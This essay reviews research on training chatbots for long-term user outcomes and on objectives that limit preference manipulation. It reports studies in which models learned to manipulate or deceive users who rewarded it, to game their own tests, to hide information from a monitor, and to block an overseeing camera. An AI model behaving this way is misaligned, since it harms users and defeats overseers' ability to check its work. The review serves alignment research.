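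In a live test, more users came back to the version trained on the combination. The researchers could not measure symptoms at this scale, so it is unknown whether that version made users less depressed. They argue that people have to return before the chatbot can help them, and that heavier users of Ash tend to improve more. But people also return when they are becoming dependent on a chatbot.

Advertisers have a longer history of training on late outcomes. *DMRL* (2026) describes methods that correct for sales that have not happened yet, and others that predict those sales from early behaviour, which serves as a surrogate outcome. Without a correction, a system that trains on Tuesday treats Monday's visitor as a lost sale, even if she buys on Friday. With harm, the system would make the opposite mistake and count everyone who has not been harmed yet as a success. The woman who left her pension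 scheme would count as a success for decades. Nobody knows how long such harms usually take to appear, which a developer would need to know to correct for this.

### One reply among forty

When an outcome finally arrives, the developer has to work out which answers contributed to it, a problem researchers call credit assignment. The shopping experiments largely avoid this problem because one short conversation leads to one purchase.

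Suppose a woman has a 20% chance of losing touch with her brother if the chatbot never flatters her, and each flattering reply adds half a percentage point. Forty flattering replies raise the chance to 40%. By the sample-size formula used earlier for rare harms, comparing people who get forty flattering replies with people who get none requires about 80 people in each group. Detecting the effect of a single flattering reply, which raises the chance from 20% to 20.5%, would require about 101,000 in each group.

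Learning that a habit is harmful is therefore far easier than finding the reply that did the damage. A developer would probably do better to score whole styles of conversation against late outcomes. *CollabLLM* (2025) takes a step in this direction by simulating the later turns of a conversation to score a reply, so a reply that leads to a bad exchange loses points. The simulation does not cover what the user does after closing the app.

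*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) studied credit assignment in a simulated food wholesaler, where a language model buys the stock for 90 days. If a restaurant receives less than it ordered, it orders less in the following weeks. In 69 of 323 runs with such customers (21%), the model's notes or reasoning connected the falling orders with the earlier shortages. In just 12 runs (3.7%), the model also protected all its customers from shortages within three days of making the connection.

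The simulator can restart from any morning with one decision changed, which provides a counterfactual that no real user's history contains. Bansal and colleagues used these restarts to train an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, then tested it on a business it had not seen. Given the same instructions, the model had losses above $10,000 in 8% of 90-day periods, down from 25% before training. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the gain could be chance. The training made the model's behaviour steadier but did not clearly raise profit, even in a simulation with fixed rules and exact accounts.

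### From a television to a pension

Hindsight simulation also needs realistic decisions. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compares simulated customers with real ones, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points in a sample of these conversations, a language model wrote the customer's next message, which Chen compared with the customer's actual message.

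The model was quite good at imitating people who eventually paid, but it made those who didn't pay seem too interested. Non-payers resisted in 25% of their real messages and 13.5% of the simulated ones. After a sales pitch, simulated customers considered the offer 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. Telling the model that it could lose interest did not solve the problem. An assistant trained on such customers might learn to push harder than it should. The 95% agreement in the *RLHS* check doesn't settle whether simulated customers behave like real ones, because the participants in that check were also playing shoppers with an assigned goal.

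A simulator's small errors grow over a long chain of events. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it gets ten steps in a row right only 35% of the time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages, and suggest simulations that adapt as events unfold.

In the bromide case, a good model would probably predict the poisoning if asked what happens to someone who salts his food with sodium bromide for three months. But the rater would see that harm only if a simulated user ate the bromide. If the man had asked about cleaning products, nearly every simulated user would clean something with it. If one reader in 1,000 would eat it instead, there would be about a 90% chance that none of 100 simulated users did, and the rater would see no harm.

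It is hard to judge whether the woman should have opted out of her pension, even though the loss is simple to calculate. The simulator can show the rater a pot that is £20,700 smaller at 67, but it also has to show what two years of extra cash did for her at 35. If the money kept her out of debt, opting out may have been the right choice.

The case of the estranged brother is the hardest of these to simulate, because the conversations may change what the woman wants as well as what she decides. After forty sympathetic replies, she may be glad to have lost touch with him and give the assistant the top rating.

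## Objectives that limit changes in what users want

Waiting a year before asking the woman to rate the chatbot's advice about her brother could make her rating even less reliable, because the chatbot would have more time to change what she wants. When a system changes what a user wants or values, the change is called a preference shift. The Hong Kong experiment, in which a five-minute conversation changed people's moral ratings, suggests that chatbots can cause such shifts.

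Researchers have proposed several training objectives that would remove the reward for shifting a user's preferences. They have tested these objectives on simulated users, toy worlds and small language-model tasks, which are very different from real people asking a chatbot about their families.

### Which version of the user should judge

Suppose the woman has two options. Option A is to make up with her brother, which is worth 6 points to her now. Option B is to break with him, which is worth 4 points to her now but would be worth 8 after the chatbot had persuaded her that he was never much of a brother.

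| How the developer scores the options | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By her initial preferences | 6 | 4 | A |
| By her final preferences | 6 | 8 | B |
| By her final preferences, minus a penalty of 3 for changing them | 6 | 5 | A |

The penalty changes the choice only if it exceeds 2, the gap between 8 and 6. With a penalty of 1, B would still score higher, 7 to 6.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) set out this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Reinforcement learning normally uses one fixed function to score what a system does. They instead let the score depend on θ, the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, so the system can earn a higher score either by serving the person better or by changing how the person judges it.

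Let r(θ, t) be the score that someone in state of mind θ gives to what happens at time t. The person starts at θ₀, is at θₜ at time t, and ends at θ_H. A developer could then maximise the average of any of these sums:

- initial preferences: Σ r(θ₀, t)
- current preferences: Σ r(θₜ, t)
- final preferences: Σ r(θ_H, t)

Using current preferences makes the result depend on how far ahead the system looks, though it may seem the fairest choice because the person living through each moment judges it. Suppose the woman scores her situation every month and the persuasion takes a month to work. Option A earns 6 points each month, while B earns 4 in the first month and 8 in every later one.

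| Months counted | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 18 | 20 |

Changing her feelings about her brother doesn't raise the score of a system trained to look one month ahead, but it does raise the score of one trained to look three months ahead. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example about a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would enjoy them if he came to believe them. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one and gains 100 for each later one, so converting him produces a net gain from the third step. They also prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and can't return from the second to the first. If the person would keep giving higher average scores after the change than they ever could without it, a system trained to look far enough ahead always scores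 higher by making the change.

Existing systems roughly correspond to some of these objectives. Recommendation systems that maximise clicks over a long period use current preferences, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Ordinary RLHF is closer to final preferences, because raters compare answers after reading them, when the answers may already have persuaded them.

### Why initial preferences can be a poor guide

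The same numbers can describe a change most people would welcome. Suppose a student can take an easy course, worth 6 points to her, or statistics, worth 4. With a good tutor she would come to enjoy statistics, and it would be worth 8. A system that judges by her initial preferences would recommend the easy course, and so would one with a penalty above 2. If the woman's brother is violent, she too may be better off for having changed her mind.

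Developers can't tell these cases apart from the numbers alone, because the numbers don't show how the change came about. Li and colleagues point out that persuasion is not in itself manipulation, since people can benefit from changing their views for good reasons. Manipulation involves exploiting someone's vulnerabilities or hiding the purpose of the influence. To allow teaching but prevent manipulation, a developer therefore has to examine the conversation as well as measure how much the user changed.

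Judging by initial preferences can also trap people in a bad state. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the developer records what he wants, the system is rewarded for keeping him believing and for winning him back if he starts to doubt. Asking him again every year might not help, because he would probably give the same answer. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial preferences might encourage unhealthy thinking that the patient would otherwise have come to question.

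A system that serves a user's initial preferences can still have an incentive to change the user. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who hates it once he becomes one. A system that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

Sometimes, though, the earlier wish should probably take priority over the later one. Someone might ask an assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then a month later ask it to order a burger. People can have preferences about their own preferences, such as wanting to stop craving cigarettes, and the mathematical framework cannot express these directly.

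Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either rewarded influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be useful. Under one of their own proposals, a system is acceptable only if every possible version of the person would be at least as well off with it as without it. This would protect Bob, but doing nothing is often the only option that qualifies, because the different versions can disagree. For example, a woman who loves her brother would seldom agree with her later self, after a bitter break with him, on what the chatbot should have told her.

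### Manipulation learned from thumbs-up ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how training on users' approval could go wrong. They trained a version of Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics.

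Before the training, the model behaved well in almost all of these conversations. Within a few rounds, it encouraged violence or drug use when users wanted support for these choices. It also told customers that failed bookings had succeeded, and left out the drawbacks of harmful choices when users were undecided.

The researchers then changed the conversations about personal problems so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from details about them and gave harmful advice only to them. Many of the details hinted that the person was gullible, but the model also targeted users without such hints. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with these users scored no worse than the original. A tester who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have had about a 36% chance of seeing none from the users who rewarded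 harmful encouragement.

Two remedies helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking customers out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

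This is good evidence that a model can learn to find and exploit users who reward bad advice. It is weaker evidence about preference shifts, because the conversations lasted only one or two turns and many of the users already wanted what the model encouraged. The researchers also tried training over as many as ten steps, but training was too unstable to produce much more harm than the shorter version. All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour.

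A milder case occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it too flattering. OpenAI later said that an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have contributed. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a paper on how users could misuse such ratings, cites OpenAI's disclosure and notes that developers repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of user feedback.

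### Penalising shifts from a baseline

A penalty on preference changes needs a baseline, because people's preferences also change for reasons unrelated to the system. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried two baselines: what users wanted at the start, and what they would have come to want if they had received random recommendations. The researchers called the changes under random recommendations "natural preference shifts."

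They first trained a model on users' past choices to predict how their preferences would change under a new recommender. They then trained the recommender to maximise the average of

r(uₜ) + ν₁ × r(u₀) + ν₂ × r(uₜ, random)

where r(u) is the value of the chosen item to someone with preferences u. The first term uses the user's current preferences, the second their initial ones, and the third the natural ones. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the baselines count, and in the experiments all three terms counted equally. The formula has no minus sign, but it works as a penalty. A recommender that turned a user into a fan of one narrow topic would score well on the first term and badly on the others.

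The test used simulated users who chose items over ten rounds. The researchers made users' choices more predictable when they held certain preferences, which gave the recommender an incentive to push users towards those preferences. The table shows the results when the recommender trained directly on these users.

| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
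|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | -0.08 | -1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Short horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by steering users towards items they would not have valued at the start. The penalty largely stopped this but reduced engagement by 30%. The researchers describe that reduction as slight, but a company that sells advertising probably would not. The penalised recommender was trained to maximise the total, so the rise in the total shows that the training worked but doesn't show that users were better off.

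In practice, a developer would have to rely on predicted preferences. When Carroll and colleagues trained the recommenders on the predictive model's simulated users, the version with a penalty still did much better than the one without, with a true total of 15.52 compared with 3.36. However, the predictive model put the worse recommender's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. The predictions were accurate enough to rank the two recommenders, but a company that approved any recommender with a predicted total above 5 would have wrongly approved the worse one.

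Choosing a baseline is harder for a chatbot, because random replies don't make a useful conversation. A developer might use a neutral chatbot as the baseline, or no conversation at all. Either way, the penalty would also apply to a tutoring chatbot that got a student interested in statistics.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes allowing some influence but limiting both the shift in any single step and the total shift over a longer period, relative to a baseline system. Suppose each of forty sympathetic replies lowers the woman's opinion of her brother by half a point. A limit of one point per reply would allow all forty, but a total limit of 10 points would not. The total limit would also need to apply across conversations, or her opinion could fall by up to 10 points in each new one.

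The developer also has to know what a user wants now, and current models are not good at inferring it. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on simulated conversation histories spanning months. The models had to infer changed preferences from life events, because the user never stated the new preferences. A new father, for example, might mention his baby without adding that he no longer wants to go out until two in the morning. All 25 models chose a preference the user had since abandoned more often than random errors would explain. A system that missed such a change might try to protect preferences the user had already given up. The same project followed 160 real people for 13 weeks around planned life events, which could help developers estimate how much preferences normally change.

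### Removing the reward for changing someone's mind

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes giving the system no credit for what it gains by influencing the user, rather than penalizing the influence. The designer first marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what state it should be in and that deliberate attempts to influence it could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example.

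When the system considers an action a, the designer calculates the reward as if the delicate part Z had developed under some default action instead:

score(a) = reward from a, with Z as it would have been under the default

In the example of the brother, the system would score option B as if it had not persuaded the woman. B is then worth 4 and A is worth 6, so the system chooses A. This method doesn't require anyone to decide how large a penalty should be.

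The researchers illustrate the idea with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short one would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. Ordinary training teaches it to push the person and collect 10 points. The path-specific objective scores the short path as if the person were still there, so the agent takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. A chatbot trained this way could respond to the woman changing her mind after talking to a friend, without having a reason to change her mind itself.

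Farquhar and colleagues also tested the objective in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. The objective slowed the change in users' preferences without noticeably reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. But it did not stop the change, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat.

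The method removes the incentive for influence, but influence can still occur as a side effect. A chatbot might flatter the woman because she enjoys it in the moment, and this might still lower her opinion of her brother. The researchers therefore require the delicate state to be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many sides. A private opinion of a brother that she discusses only with the chatbot may be less stable.

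The objective also has practical drawbacks. Someone has to draw up a causal model, decide which parts are delicate, and at least partly observe beliefs that people may never express. Experiments alone cannot determine the path-specific effect beyond a single step, so the developer needs a simulation or further assumptions. If a student's interests count as delicate, the objective does not reward a tutoring system for benefits that come from making her more interested in statistics.

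### Rewarding one step at a time

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. The third reply to the woman could earn credit for making her easier to please at the fortieth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method from Google DeepMind that removes this credit. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. For step i, the two kinds of training try to maximise

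- ordinary reinforcement learning: rᵢ + γ × rᵢ₊₁ + γ² × rᵢ₊₂ + ...
- MONA: rᵢ + approvalᵢ

where r is the immediate reward and γ again discounts later ones. The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be in the future. The overseer can take as long as necessary, or even commission research, but must not base the judgement on what happened after the step. If the overseer thinks that calling the brother toxic will do harm, that reply gets a low score even if it would have made the woman a more satisfied user.

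The researchers tested MONA on three tasks.

- **Writing code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass, and its programs were poor. With MONA, it earned a lower score during training but wrote better programs.
- **Deciding on loans.** The same kind of model summarised an application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, where a monitor missed it. The MONA version did not do this, and made decisions about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.
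- **Moving blocks.** In a simple grid world, an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. An ordinary agent with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera that was watching the hole and push in two. The MONA agent pushed in one.

None of these tasks involved a person whose preferences changed. The results show that MONA can stop a system from using early steps to corrupt a later score, as a chatbot would if it changed a user's preferences to get better ratings.

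MONA doesn't prevent bad behaviour that takes only one step if the overseer likes that step. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. If the overseer enjoys flattery or fails to recognise it, all forty replies can still earn high scores. MONA also prevents the system from learning good strategies that the overseer can't appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues consider this drawback too serious for today's systems, and recommend MONA only as preparation for much more capable ones.

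They also disagree with using hindsight simulation, the method behind the more honest shopping assistants. When they based MONA's approval on the simulated result of each loan summary, the model went back to hiding nationality in the tone. They argue that for very capable future systems, it would be safer to rely on an overseer's foresight and deal with sycophancy separately. A chatbot can change how the woman feels about losing her brother, a problem that didn't arise in the shopping experiments because talking to a customer can't change a television's resolution.

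### What developers test and promise

Google has started to test its models for manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) expands on tests published with its Gemini 3 Pro model and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. They measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether it changed people's beliefs and decisions, some of which had real stakes. A developer needs both measurements because a model may use manipulative tactics without effect, or change people's minds by giving good reasons.

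Other developers have published rules for how their chatbots should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to be sycophantic. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model not to flatter people or try to maximise their engagement or reliance. The constitution treats reliance as more acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection.

That last test relies on what the user would think after careful consideration, rather than on their initial or final preferences. It could allow the student to learn statistics while protecting Bob from conspiracy theories. But the model or its developer has to estimate what the user would conclude, and a chatbot that has spent months agreeing with someone may estimate this poorly. These rules also don't set a measurable limit on how far a user's preferences may change.

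### The dispute over long and short horizons

Those who want a longer horizon worry mainly about late harms that immediate ratings miss, such as the smaller pension. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for users' well-being, criticises single-session ratings for this reason. Mitchell and colleagues also want developers to build long-term measures of users' well-being into training.

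A longer horizon can also reduce the incentive for some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons for its recommendations partly to avoid clickbait.

The case for a shorter horizon is that a system can't learn a ten-step plan for changing someone if its training rewards only one step at a time. Influence that lowers reward at first also becomes less worthwhile when the system has little time to make up the loss. But training with a short horizon can still reward influence that works immediately, such as flattery. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

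Both approaches require evidence that developers mostly lack.

| | Longer horizon | Shorter horizon with an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer has to measure | Late outcomes, the user's preferences before and after, and how both would have changed without the system | How well the overseer predicts late outcomes, and how far preferences move across many conversations |
| What happens if the measurement is poor | The system may earn approval by changing the user | The system may repeat advice that sounds wise but causes harm later |

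Long-term studies are therefore still needed even with a shorter horizon. Overseers can only guess which replies will help people if they have never seen what happens after someone leaves a pension scheme, or after someone has forty conversations with a chatbot about a difficult relative.

The best choice may depend on the kind of outcome. A chatbot can't change a pension balance by persuading its owner to be happy with it, so a longer horizon is relatively safe if the reward depends on the balance, though the value of the extra cash would still depend partly on the woman's own judgement. The estrangement has no comparable measure. Her contact with her brother is easy to count, but rewarding more of it would be dangerous if he is violent, and rewarding her satisfaction would also reward the chatbot for changing her mind. For the estrangement, an overseer who judges each reply seems safer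 than a reward based on how she feels a year later, provided the overseer doesn't prefer replies just because they take her side.
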